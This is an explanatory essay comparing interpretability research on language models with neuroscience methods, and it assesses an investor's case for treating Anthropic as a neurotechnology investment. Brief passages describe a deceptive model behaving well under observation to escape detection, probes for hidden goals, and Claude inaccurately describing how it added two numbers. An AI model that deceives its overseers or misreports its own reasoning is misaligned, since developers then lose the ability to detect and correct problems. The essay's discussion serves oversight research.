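# Neuroscience-inspired interpretability of frontier AI models and the NeuroAI investment case for it

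## Background: studying a brain and studying a language model

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Much of this work on neural networks resembles brain science. Researchers record from single units, decode information from the activity of many units, remove or stimulate parts of the network, and trace the connections between units. Some investors see this resemblance as a reason to back the companies that do the work. How much the resemblance matters depends partly on what kind of object a language model is and partly on how much of the method came from neuroscience.

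### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Modern large language models use a network design from 2017 called the transformer. Given some text, a transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment that means nothing by itself. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

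The model then swaps each of these numbers for a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. This step is the embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and everything that happens on the way is arithmetic. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position in the text the residual stream. Each layer takes in the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so what comes out at the top is a plain sum:

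final vector = embedding + what the attention layers added + what the MLP layers added

Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and what a head adds at position i is

hᵢ = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, V and O are tables of learned numbers, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of position j in the mix that the head delivers to position i. The shares going to each position add up to one, and the head computes them for each text by comparing the vectors at the two positions. V and O determine what information moves, and A determines where it moves from and to. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start with traces of both the animal and the sport meanings and lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier.

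An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It passes the vector through a set of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. These are what people usually mean by "neurons" in a language model. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

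A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers its parts produce while processing a text, and they differ from text to text. Very loosely, weights correspond to the strengths of synapses in a brain, and activations to the firing of its neurons.

The correspondence between brain and model breaks down in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect a single entry in the stream to mean anything. A neuroscientist recording from a cell knows that the cell is a real unit of the brain, but researchers studying the residual stream have to find the units first. One way to do this is with sparse autoencoders, which are separate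 networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features.

### Why nobody wrote the computation

Engineers write the code for the layers and the training procedure, but they do not write the weights. During training, the network predicts the next token over a very large amount of text, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights towards other goals, such as following instructions. Any procedures the network acquires for grammar or arithmetic are by-products of this training.

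Asking a language model how it reached an answer is a poor substitute for examining its internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model, Claude, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total while another computes the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. No engineer designed this method. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, perhaps because people explain addition that way in the text it learned from.

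Reading the specification does not help much either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, observe that one could write out a language model in full as a single huge mathematical function and still have no explanation of what it does in a particular case. The term "black box" is a little misleading, since the developer can inspect every number in the model. Engineers know the hardware, the algorithm and the training objective, as Keller and Eisenmann note, but the model's behaviour still surprises them.

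Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover the computation a model performs. Elhage and colleagues compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Attribution methods, by contrast, only score which words or pixels of the input mattered most to an output. Millière and Buckner distinguish a broad sense of "mechanistic interpretability", which covers any search for the causal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, from a narrow one that carries particular theoretical assumptions and intervention methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the broad sense and includes studies of neurons, features, circuits and whole populations of units. The broad sense is a better fit for a comparison with neuroscience, which also works at all of these scales.

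### What people mean by NeuroAI

For many neuroscientists, NeuroAI means building better AI by learning from the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, April 2026) defines it as "neuroscience-informed artificial intelligence". The paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025 with about seventy researchers and programme managers. It identifies three gaps in current AI that brain research could help to close: AI copes badly with the physical world, does not keep learning after deployment, and uses too much energy and data. It does not list the difficulty of understanding existing models among these gaps.

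Others use "NeuroAI" for the reverse, AI that helps scientists study brains. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* reports on a workshop with nearly 2,000 attendees, where speakers looked forward to "virtual neuroscience" and eventually a predictive model of the human brain. A good deal of the workshop also covered neuromorphic chips, hardware that imitates the brain's structure, so even one agency uses the term for several things. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), which examines whether large AI models will transform brain science, cautions that Ptolemy's epicycles also predicted planetary motion well but explained nothing about its mechanism.

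The label is also used for brain-computer interfaces, which can be built without understanding how a language model works. These devices pick up signals from a living nervous system or send signals into it, often using AI for the decoding.

Applying the methods of neuroscience to AI models is a separate kind of NeuroAI work, and the only one of these that bears directly on whether anyone can understand a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time. Success in the other kinds is little evidence that anyone can, because a robot controller copied from an octopus could be as opaque as a transformer.

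### From visual cortex to language models

In work published in 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex and found some that responded to edges. The discovery earned them a Nobel prize and influenced the design of artificial neural networks. Zador and colleagues trace a line from Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual hierarchy through Kunihiko Fukushima to Yann LeCun and the convolutional networks that came to dominate image recognition. The work also gave AI researchers a method of showing a system many stimuli, recording from one unit, and describing what activates it.

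Neuroscientists grew less sure that describing single cells was enough. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed that individual cells might each represent an object or a face. Later researchers studied the information that many cells carry jointly, and then how the joint activity changes over time. Experiments with lesions and electrical stimulation confirmed that face-selective cells take part in recognising faces, but did not show what those cells compute.

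Research on image models then repeated much of this history in a few years. In 2014 visualisations showed simple patterns in a network's early layers and complex ones in later layers, and other studies found units that detect particular objects. By 2018 researchers had evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it, though experiments that altered units showed that some do matter. Hu and colleagues present this repetition as a warning. It also suggests that researchers took up neuroscience's techniques more readily than its later doubts about them.

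The work that gave "circuits" their current meaning began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The group, then at OpenAI, studied the image-recognition network InceptionV1 and proposed that individual neurons, and even individual weights, were worth serious investigation. They defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, and credited three of them to visual neuroscience: collecting the natural images that excite a unit, testing it on synthetic images, and plotting its response as the stimulus rotates. As the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

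Olah and colleagues thank many neuroscientists, including Brian Wandell, who criticized them in 2019 for not using tuning curves (plots of response against a property such as orientation). Neuroscience was one of several influences on their work. Their main analogy was to the microscope and the birth of cell biology, and they took the idea of a "circuit motif", a pattern that recurs across many circuits, from systems biology.

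In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, a team at Anthropic that included Chris Olah, extended the project to language models. They began with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLP layers. Journalists and researchers have continued to compare the work to the study of the brain. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes the field as a kind of "neuroscience" for AI, and Anthropic calls its own tools an "AI microscope" inspired by neuroscience.

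Transformers have a weaker connection to the brain than convolutional networks do, though. Convolutional networks took part of their design from the visual cortex and process images, as the cortex does. For transformers, Zador and colleagues cite only the general principle that the cortex directs its processing resources selectively to relevant inputs. A method that worked on image models because of what they share with the visual cortex might not work as well on language models.

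### Which methods were borrowed

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the tools of the two fields in detail. It shows that the tools are similar, which is a weaker claim than that one field took them from the other. If AI researchers took a method from neuroscience, neuroscience contributed something valuable and may have more to contribute. If they developed the method independently, the similarity mainly shows that both fields face a similar problem, and a background in neuroscience looks like less of an advantage.

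| Method in brains | Counterpart in models | Origin of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Single-unit recording: find the stimuli that make one cell fire | Neuron or feature labelling: find the inputs that raise one activation | Borrowed openly from visual neuroscience |
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis: train a classifier on a scan's activity pattern | Linear probe: train a simple classifier on activations | Older in neuroscience, at least partly reinvented around 2016 |
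| Lesion or temporary inactivation: see which abilities fail | Ablation: zero or remove a part and see what fails | Parallel, with no clear line of descent; some recent borrowing |
| Electrical or magnetic stimulation | Steering: add a chosen direction to the activations | Mixed: brain stimulation and older work on word vectors |
| Wiring map (connectome) | Circuit tracing: find the connected parts behind a behaviour | Vocabulary from biology, technique closer to software reverse engineering |

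Linear probes are the best-documented case of reinvention. The brain version uses functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel has a volume of 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Decoding the Brain* explains the method with a hypothetical experiment in which volunteers look at striped gratings in two orientations to test whether the two produce distinguishable patterns across voxels. *A Window into the Brain* describes how the researcher splits the scans into two sets, trains a classifier on one and counts how often it is right on the other. A probe is a classifier trained and tested in the same way on a language model's activations instead of voxels.

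Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, credit neuroscience with the idea of probing, citing studies from 2003 onwards, and say several groups brought it to AI in 2016. One of those groups, Alain and Bengio, seems to have reached the idea differently. Their paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), likens probes to thermometers and starts from a puzzle in information theory. No layer can add information about the input, yet a linear classifier does better on the deeper layers. Their related-work section discusses other analyses of networks but no brain imaging. Keller and Eisenmann are right that probes are "essentially equivalent" to multi-voxel pattern analysis as a procedure, but their claim that neuroscience heavily inspired the approach does not fit Alain and Bengio's paper.

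It is hard to show that ablation came to interpretability from neuroscience, because switching off a part to see what breaks is an obvious test of any machine. Some recent work does borrow directly from neuroscience. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, 2026) used data from 410 people whose strokes had caused aphasia, a language impairment. The study trained models to predict the site of brain damage from a patient's pattern of errors. It also disturbed the layers of language models, gave the disturbed models the patients' clinical tests, and projected their errors onto the map of human lesions. The study leaves open whether similar errors in a patient and a damaged model have similar causes.

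Steering has roots in both neuroscience and language research. TIME describes how Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude mention the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. Anthropic modelled a later experiment on the electrical and magnetic stimulation of brains. While Claude was composing a rhyming couplet, researchers subtracted the concept "rabbit" from its activations, and the line ended in "habit" instead. Language researchers already had a reason to treat directions as meaningful. He and colleagues recall that work in 2013 had shown that directions between word vectors capture relations such as that of a country to its capital.

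Wiring maps are the loosest match in the table. Neuroscientists spent years mapping the complete connectome of the fruit fly's brain, and the earlier map of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. A model's developers have the full wiring diagram from the start, so circuit tracing aims to find which connections matter for a given behaviour, which a connectome alone doesn't show. Activation patching, one of its main tools, copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them cause an output. It has little precedent in brain research, and He and colleagues describe the equivalent operation in living tissue as often technically infeasible.

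## The investors' argument, step by step

Kaleida Capital is a San Diego venture firm founded by Ariane Tom, who trained as a neuroengineer at Stanford. Her biography on One Mind's *Accelerator Advisor* page describes the firm as focused on early-stage start-ups in precision neuroscience and neurotechnology. Most of the companies it backs work directly on the nervous system, with products such as brain implants and a prosthetic retina. In 2024 Kaleida also invested in Anthropic, and founders, researchers and other investors kept asking Tom why. She answered in *Why Kaleida Capital Backed Anthropic* (May 2026), the clearest statement of the case for treating a frontier AI developer as a neurotechnology investment.

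### A wider meaning for neurotechnology

Tom begins by widening the definition of neurotechnology to cover all "systems that measure, model, interface with, or learn from neural systems". She places Anthropic in one of her categories, computational neurotechnology, which includes AI systems "informed by neural principles".

International bodies define the field more narrowly. UNESCO, whose member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025, defines the term as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. The definition in the OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) also covers tools that "emulate" neural systems, but only those "of natural persons". Claude fits neither definition well. Tom can use a broader definition, but putting Anthropic and an implant maker in the same category doesn't show that they have much in common.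 "Informed by neural principles" is also a generous description of Claude, because little of the transformer's design comes from the brain.

Interpretability gives Tom a better link to neuroscience. She writes that much of brain science studies how neural systems encode what they sense, store memories and generate behaviour, and that interpretability researchers ask a "parallel question" about what happens inside a model. Anthropic appealed to her because it was trying to understand its models as well as scale them up. She expects the most important platforms to be those that become both "more powerful and more understandable" over time.

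Some of Tom's other reasons have nothing to do with understanding models. She notes that the brain runs on roughly 20 watts and suggests that neuroscience could help make AI more efficient, which is a better argument for backing a maker of brain-inspired chips. She also expects frontier models to become general infrastructure that speeds up drug development and brain data analysis. That could make Anthropic very valuable even if nobody ever understood how Claude works, so a rise in the company's value would not by itself confirm the interpretability part of her thesis.

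### The argument in five steps

Tom does not set out her argument formally. Reconstructed with some help from other investors and from the people they back, it runs as follows:

1. Brains and AI models pose the same scientific question: how does a large network of simple units represent information and produce behaviour?
2. Methods and expertise therefore carry over from one to the other.
3. These methods make models more understandable even as the models grow more capable.
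4. Developers who understand their models better can make them safer.
5. This understanding and safety have commercial value, and some of that value reaches the people who invested in the developer.

Tom cites no studies for any of the five steps in her case for the Anthropic investment. She gives reasons for step 1 and one relevant fact for step 3, and mostly asserts the rest. *Foundation Models for the Brain* (Tom and Rice, 2026), published two weeks earlier, lists five papers, all of them about brains or brain signals.

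**Step 1, the shared question.** At this level of generality, Tom's comparison matches what the two fields do. She limits it herself, writing that modern AI "is not a replica of the brain" and differs from it in architecture, training dynamics and physical material. Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability start-up Goodfire, goes further in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. He mentions the idea of universality, that different networks tend to develop similar circuits, and says that some circuits in vision models resemble those in the visual cortex. If that were true in general, researchers could learn something about one kind of network by studying the other, but otherwise the two fields could ask the same question and get unrelated answers.

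**Step 2, the transfer of methods.** Tom implies this step more than she argues for it. She says her firm's background in neuroengineering helps it judge technical claims and see where biological analogies are useful and "where they are overstated". The caveat is sensible, but she gives no example of an overstated analogy, so it is hard to know which ones she would give up.

Ho makes the case more directly, saying that many interpretability researchers come from computational neuroscience or cognitive science, where they spent much of their time trying to get any signal at all out of a neuron. In a model, he says, they have perfect access to the neurons, weights and attention patterns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, urging neuroscientists to join the field because data on artificial networks are much easier to collect.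 But complete access is also a reason to doubt this step. Neuroscientists designed many of their methods for sparse and noisy recordings, and those may not be the best methods for a system in which researchers can read and change every number. Ho himself also describes the circuits in models as "really alien cognition".

**Step 3, understanding that keeps up with growth.** Tom's phrase "more powerful and more understandable" could mean that researchers understand more each year, or that their understanding keeps pace with the models. Only the second would be very reassuring, because a developer that understands twice as much about a model ten times as complicated has fallen behind. Tom's only support is that Anthropic invests in interpretability, which is true but doesn't show what the research has achieved.

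Other backers of interpretability start from the opposite observation. Menlo Ventures writes in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that models become "more and more opaque" as they get bigger and better, and treats this as the reason to pay for tools. Amodei likewise describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, with interpretability behind. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On that guess, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts.

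The forecasts vary widely. Amodei says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he would bet confidently on a true "MRI for AI" over a horizon of five to ten years. Ho's interviewers introduce him as predicting that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Step 3 is therefore a bet that research will reverse the current trend, although Tom's wording makes it sound more like a property of good companies.

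**Step 4, from understanding to safety.** Tom says only that people often discuss interpretability in connection with safety, governance and trust, and that these are important. Amodei argues that developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour they cannot predict, and that watching a model from the outside is a poor way to catch deception, because a deceptive model would try to behave well under observation. He hopes for a "brain scan" that finds such problems before release. Developers would then try to fix the model and scan it again, as a doctor uses MRI before and after prescribing a drug. He concedes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". Finding a problem makes a model safer only if the developer can fix it or is willing to withhold the model.

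**Step 5, from safety to returns.** This step claims that customers will pay for understanding and that the money will reach the investor. Salesforce Ventures' *AI Needs Interpretability* (2026) addresses the first claim, citing a UBS survey of 130 IT executives in which the most common obstacle to adopting AI was unclear return on investment. Salesforce Ventures adds, from its own observation, that a big cause is that customers cannot make models behave reliably. The survey result does not establish that cause, let alone that interpretability is the remedy. Amodei gives the more specific example of mortgage lending, where a lender legally required to explain its decisions cannot use an unexplainable model, however accurate it is.

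But companies have often made money from products they did not understand. One of Ho's interviewers makes this point about medicines, and Ho concedes a lot in reply. He says engineers scaled up steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and that although some blew up, they still started the Industrial Revolution. He thinks AI, too, can get "really, really far" as a black box.

Amodei says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", and in the same passage he invites competitors to prevent this by investing more in it themselves. If they do, or if they use published methods, the public may get safer models while Anthropic's shareholders gain no particular financial advantage.

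Steps 3 to 5 could hold even if step 2 fails, because interpretability could succeed with methods that do not draw on brain science. In that case, a neurotechnology investor would be no better placed than a software engineer to pick successful investments.

### An explanation written two years later

Tom published her reasons about two years after the purchase, and Kaleida Capital's earlier public material does not mention them. An undated early version of its *Select Neurotech & AI Portfolio* describes Anthropic as a leading generative AI company with a major new investment from Amazon and a position alongside OpenAI. A later version refers to "reliable and interpretable intelligence" instead. It also includes OpenAI, which it connects to neurotechnology through OpenAI's backing of Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company.

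Kaleida Capital published an account of its investment philosophy between the purchase and the essay, apparently in 2025. It gave four criteria: how faithfully a technology captures biological signals, how well it decodes them, how well it works with the brain's plasticity, and whether the founders know neuroscience, software and clinical practice. The firm illustrated these with four portfolio companies, which did not include Anthropic. The plasticity criterion is hard to apply to a company that develops language models.

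This doesn't show that Tom invented the rationale afterwards. A one-line description on a portfolio page may leave out some of the reasons for an investment, and Anthropic had been publishing interpretability research since 2021, so she could well have had it in mind. But once a company has done well, a purchase can look wise for reasons other than the ones behind it. The purchase also doesn't show how strongly the firm believed in the thesis. F4 Fund's directory entry, *Kaleida Capital*, calls the stake "investment exposure" and doesn't give the size of the firm's investments.

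Tom also gains if people believe her. On its page *Gain Early Access to the Neurotech Frontier*, Kaleida invites outside investors to join through a fund, single-deal vehicles and a syndicate. Her biography on Kaleida Capital's *Our Team* page presents an early position in Anthropic as part of a "high-performing portfolio". The others who make the argument have similar interests. Amodei runs Anthropic, Ho sells interpretability tools, and Menlo and Salesforce Ventures were both announcing investments in Ho's company. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for the argument.

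### Whether a finding changes a decision

Kaleida already has a good test for separating products from promising science, though Tom proposed it for other kinds of companies. Her January overview, *NeuroAI Is Here* (2026), lists five kinds of NeuroAI business: brain-computer interfaces, software that decodes neural activity, tools for precision neuroscience, interfaces that adapt to a user's mental state, and brain-inspired AI and computing. Interpretability is not among them. Anthropic comes closest to the last category, but interpretability is not brain-inspired design.

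To pass the commercial test that Tom set there, a signal has to be "reliable enough to change a decision", or lead to better results or to a product that people will take up. A successful laboratory demonstration is not enough. She also told investors to ask whether a system generalises beyond one laboratory or one subject. Tom and Rice repeated the point in April, writing that a product has to work reliably across users, settings and time.

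This test applies to signals from models as well as from brains. A linear probe that reads deception from a model's activations yields a signal in the same sense as an electrode does, and someone has to decide whether to act on it. An investor who believes that studying brains and studying models involve the same question can hardly object to judging both signals the same way.

Interpretability researchers have independently arrived at nearly the same standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging the field by the actions it makes possible, which they define as human decisions "that would not have been taken otherwise". They grade work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action's usefulness. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged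 by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

The word "otherwise" introduces a baseline, the simpler or cheaper method that a new one has to beat. Suppose a probe finds signs of a hidden goal in a model and the developer delays the release. If ordinary behavioural tests had already given the developer reason to delay, the probe changed nothing. Interpretability was worth paying for if those tests had found no problem and the probe was right. Reliability matters as much as beating the baseline, because a persuasive but false explanation can make a decision worse, for example by convincing a bank that a biased lending model is fair.

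The test is fair for steps 4 and 5, where somebody has to release a model, repair it or pay for it. It is less suited to the earlier steps, which are about whether the science is right. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work keeps its value even when no action follows from it. Their example is a 2021 study that described MLP layers as a kind of memory that stores keys and values. The study recommended no specific action, but later researchers based model-editing methods on it. A laboratory can wait for results like that, but a venture fund has to return money to its backers, usually within about ten years, so even an excellent discovery can come too late to support step 5.

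## Theory: what it would take to understand a network

The first two steps of the investors' argument assume that people know what an explanation of a network would look like. Neuroscientists were arguing about this decades before the first large language model. Several of their arguments bear on how far interpretability research could go, regardless of experimental results.

### Marr's three levels

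In 1976 David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed studying any information-processing system at several levels. Neuroscientists now usually distinguish three. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

For the sum 36 + 59, the task at the computational level is to turn two numbers into their total. Learning to do this helps a language model predict its training text, which contains many correct sums. Several algorithms work. A schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1. A computer adds 100100 and 111011 in binary and gets 1011111. Claude combines a rough total with an exact last digit. The same algorithm can also run on very different parts, since carrying works with a pencil,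 an abacus or gears.

A discovery at one level reveals little about the others. A thousand test questions may show that a model can add, but not which of these algorithms it uses, since they all give 95. If researchers switch off one attention head and the model can no longer add, they have found a part that addition depends on. But the head might handle the carry, move the digits to where another part uses them, or register the plus sign. Someone who knows the algorithm still doesn't know which parts of the network run it.

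### What cognitive neuroscientists recommend

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticize many interpretability studies for stopping at the implementation level. In these studies, researchers find a component that affects the output and treat its location as the explanation, without saying what the component does. This can mislead people who want to change a model. Earlier research traced factual knowledge in a GPT model to its middle MLP layers, but a later study found that knowing where a fact is stored doesn't guarantee that an edit there will change it.

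Brain researchers made the same mistake earlier. They had long known which circuits speech processing depends on, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood what each structure did only after theorists proposed the steps of the computation. Large projects to map the brain's wiring were supposed to reveal how the brain thinks, but they disappointed many of their supporters, partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one mental function.

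Vilas and colleagues propose, as a remedy, working on all the levels together. They add a fourth level, between the algorithm and the parts, for "primitives", the basic operations that a network learns in training and then combines. Their example is recalling a fact, which they write as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris).

| Level | What an explanation of factual recall has to supply |
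|---|---|
| Computational | Given (France, capital, ?), return the attribute that completes a true fact |
| Algorithmic | Score every candidate answer for its association with the subject, with the relation and with both, combine the scores, and pick the highest |
| Primitives | A key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern in the input and its value supplies associated information |
| Implementation | The MLP or attention layers that hold these keys and values |

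If combining the scores means simply adding them, the algorithm fits on one line:

answer = the attribute A with the largest h(A, subject) + h(A, relation) + h(A, subject and relation)

Work at each level narrows the options at the others. For instance, a transformer cannot run every conceivable algorithm, and researchers who have a proposed algorithm know what to look for in the layers.

Vilas and colleagues also want "severe tests", a term from the philosophy of science. Researchers should ask how likely their method would be to show that a proposed mechanism was absent if it really were. At a minimum, they should predict something they wouldn't expect of an untrained model. They should also try their methods on systems whose design they already know, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did in 2017 with a microprocessor.

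This is good advice, but Vilas and colleagues offer it in a position paper. They build the recall example from other people's results and do not show that researchers who follow the framework understand models better. For step 2 of the investors' argument, neuroscience mostly contributes caution here about what a result proves, and people from other fields could supply that too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) points out that medicine and physics also rely on mechanistic explanations, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, propose that philosophers help clarify the field's concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them.

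### Circuits of units or patterns across a population

Neuroscientists also disagree about which parts an explanation should mention. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of what brain research could do for AI safety, describes two traditions. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains behaviour through individual neurons and their connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the activity of the whole population as the thing to explain. The population's state at any moment is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a computation is a path through that space.

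The population view pays off when the path stays in a small part of the space. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of a simulated network of 5,000 units whose connections keep its activity within six dimensions:

x(t) = U z(t)

Here x(t) is the list of the 5,000 units' activities at time t, z(t) is a list of six numbers, and U is a fixed table that converts one into the other. A researcher who recorded the units one at a time would collect 5,000 different response profiles, each a mixture of the same six signals.

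Interpretability researchers had a similar reason to look beyond single neurons. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of neurons have a single meaning, depending on the model and the criterion. Removing the neurons involved in a behaviour often fails to eliminate it, because other neurons can perform the same function.

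Representation engineering, which researchers introduced under that name in 2023, takes up the population view. In a simple version, they run a model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and subtract the average activations:

v = average activation on honest prompts − average activation on dishonest prompts

They can then measure how far a new activation points along v, or add some multiple of v to steer the model.

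The two camps overlap. The features that Olah and colleagues studied were already directions, so research on circuits does not have to treat the single neuron as its basic unit. The bigger difference is that representation engineers choose a concept in advance and look for its direction, while circuit researchers hope to discover the model's own concepts and how they connect. Choosing in advance is quicker, but researchers won't find concepts they didn't think of. A direction is also only part of an algorithmic explanation. One that tracked the rough size of a sum would show that the model represents the size, but not how it computed the size from 36 and 59. Circuit researchers still have to choose which components and behaviours to examine, and Vilas and colleagues warn that a method that works on a toy network may not scale.

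### Every number is available

The first reason for optimism is that researchers can have much more access to a model than to a brain. At the time of the roadmap, neuroscientists could record nearly every neuron at once only in animals as small as the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish. The most they had recorded in a mouse was about a million neurons. A model's developers can read and change every number in the model and repeat any run. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* adds that they can also record and repeat its entire training history, which nobody can do with a person's upbringing.

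Mineault and colleagues call interpretability "in a sense, an ideal neuroscience". They also think the largest transformers have at least a hundred times fewer computing elements and connections than a human brain. Although artificial networks are smaller and easier to access, brains have some features that may make them easier to interpret. Neurons with similar responses often sit close together, and the brain's representations may be less tangled than a language model's. Evolution has also preserved many structures across species, so biologists can learn about one animal by studying another.

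Mineault and colleagues also doubt the value of borrowing methods that neuroscientists designed for noisy, partial recordings. They add that some of the most powerful remaining tools describe recurrent systems, whose activity feeds back on itself over time, and that many popular AI systems have no clear counterpart to these. They suggest that interpretability researchers may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's useful insights, and they see more neglected potential in neuroscientists adopting methods from interpretability. If they are right, Anthropic's research might help a neurotechnology company more than neurotechnology would help Anthropic.

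### Whether a short explanation exists

With complete access to a network, we can describe it completely, but the description could be too long for anyone to follow. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think this is likely for any network that does something complicated.

They start by comparing two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games. Advice that ruled out half of them would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, so it would barely help. Good play seems to depend on a very long list of rules, and however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter. Centuries of instruction books have not reduced Go to a few rules, and a network that plays it well has to contain that complexity in some form.

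The same goes for knowledge of the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle would allow anyone to work this out. A network has to store such facts one by one. Its designers can write the learning procedure in under 100 lines of code because the bulk of the information comes from the data:

trained weights = learning procedure (architecture, training data, random starting values)

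Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people understand networks best through the recipe that produces them. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

They also reject a popular comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure predict a gas's behaviour very well without anyone tracking every atom, and many neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description in the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that a gas is easy to summarise because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas a neuron may be unlike any other and carry the effects of experience from birth. A rough summary of the brain could still help to predict, say, eye movements, but it could not do what the brain does.

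The argument is plausible, but it isn't a proof. The recipe sets an upper limit on the length of a network's shortest description, because anyone with the code, the data and the starting values could train it again, but it sets no lower limit. The evidence that networks are hard to compress is mostly that people have tried and not got very far. Researchers could not readily shrink image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the shrunken versions were not readable. Lillicrap and Kording call their claim about brains a conjecture and accept that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network, though they have no doubt that this would be far easier than understanding a human brain.

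Some networks become simpler as they learn. In "grokking", a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls at that point. But the classic demonstrations used small arithmetic tasks, which have short rules to find and so are more like tic-tac-toe than knowledge about balloons.

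The recall example suggests a better reply. A model's store of facts may be too long to summarise, but the procedure for looking one up has only a few steps, and a person can understand how a library catalogue works without having read the books. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the related hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. Skill at Go may not divide so neatly into a store and a procedure, and nobody knows how much of a frontier model's reasoning does. The reply is also of limited help with safety, because a developer looking for a hidden goal needs to know what is in the store. But the developer needs only a reliable answer to that one question, not a description good enough to replace the model.

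### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott based advice about funding on similar worries. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, they argue that large models are complex systems like the weather, and that meteorologists do not forecast by tracking molecules.

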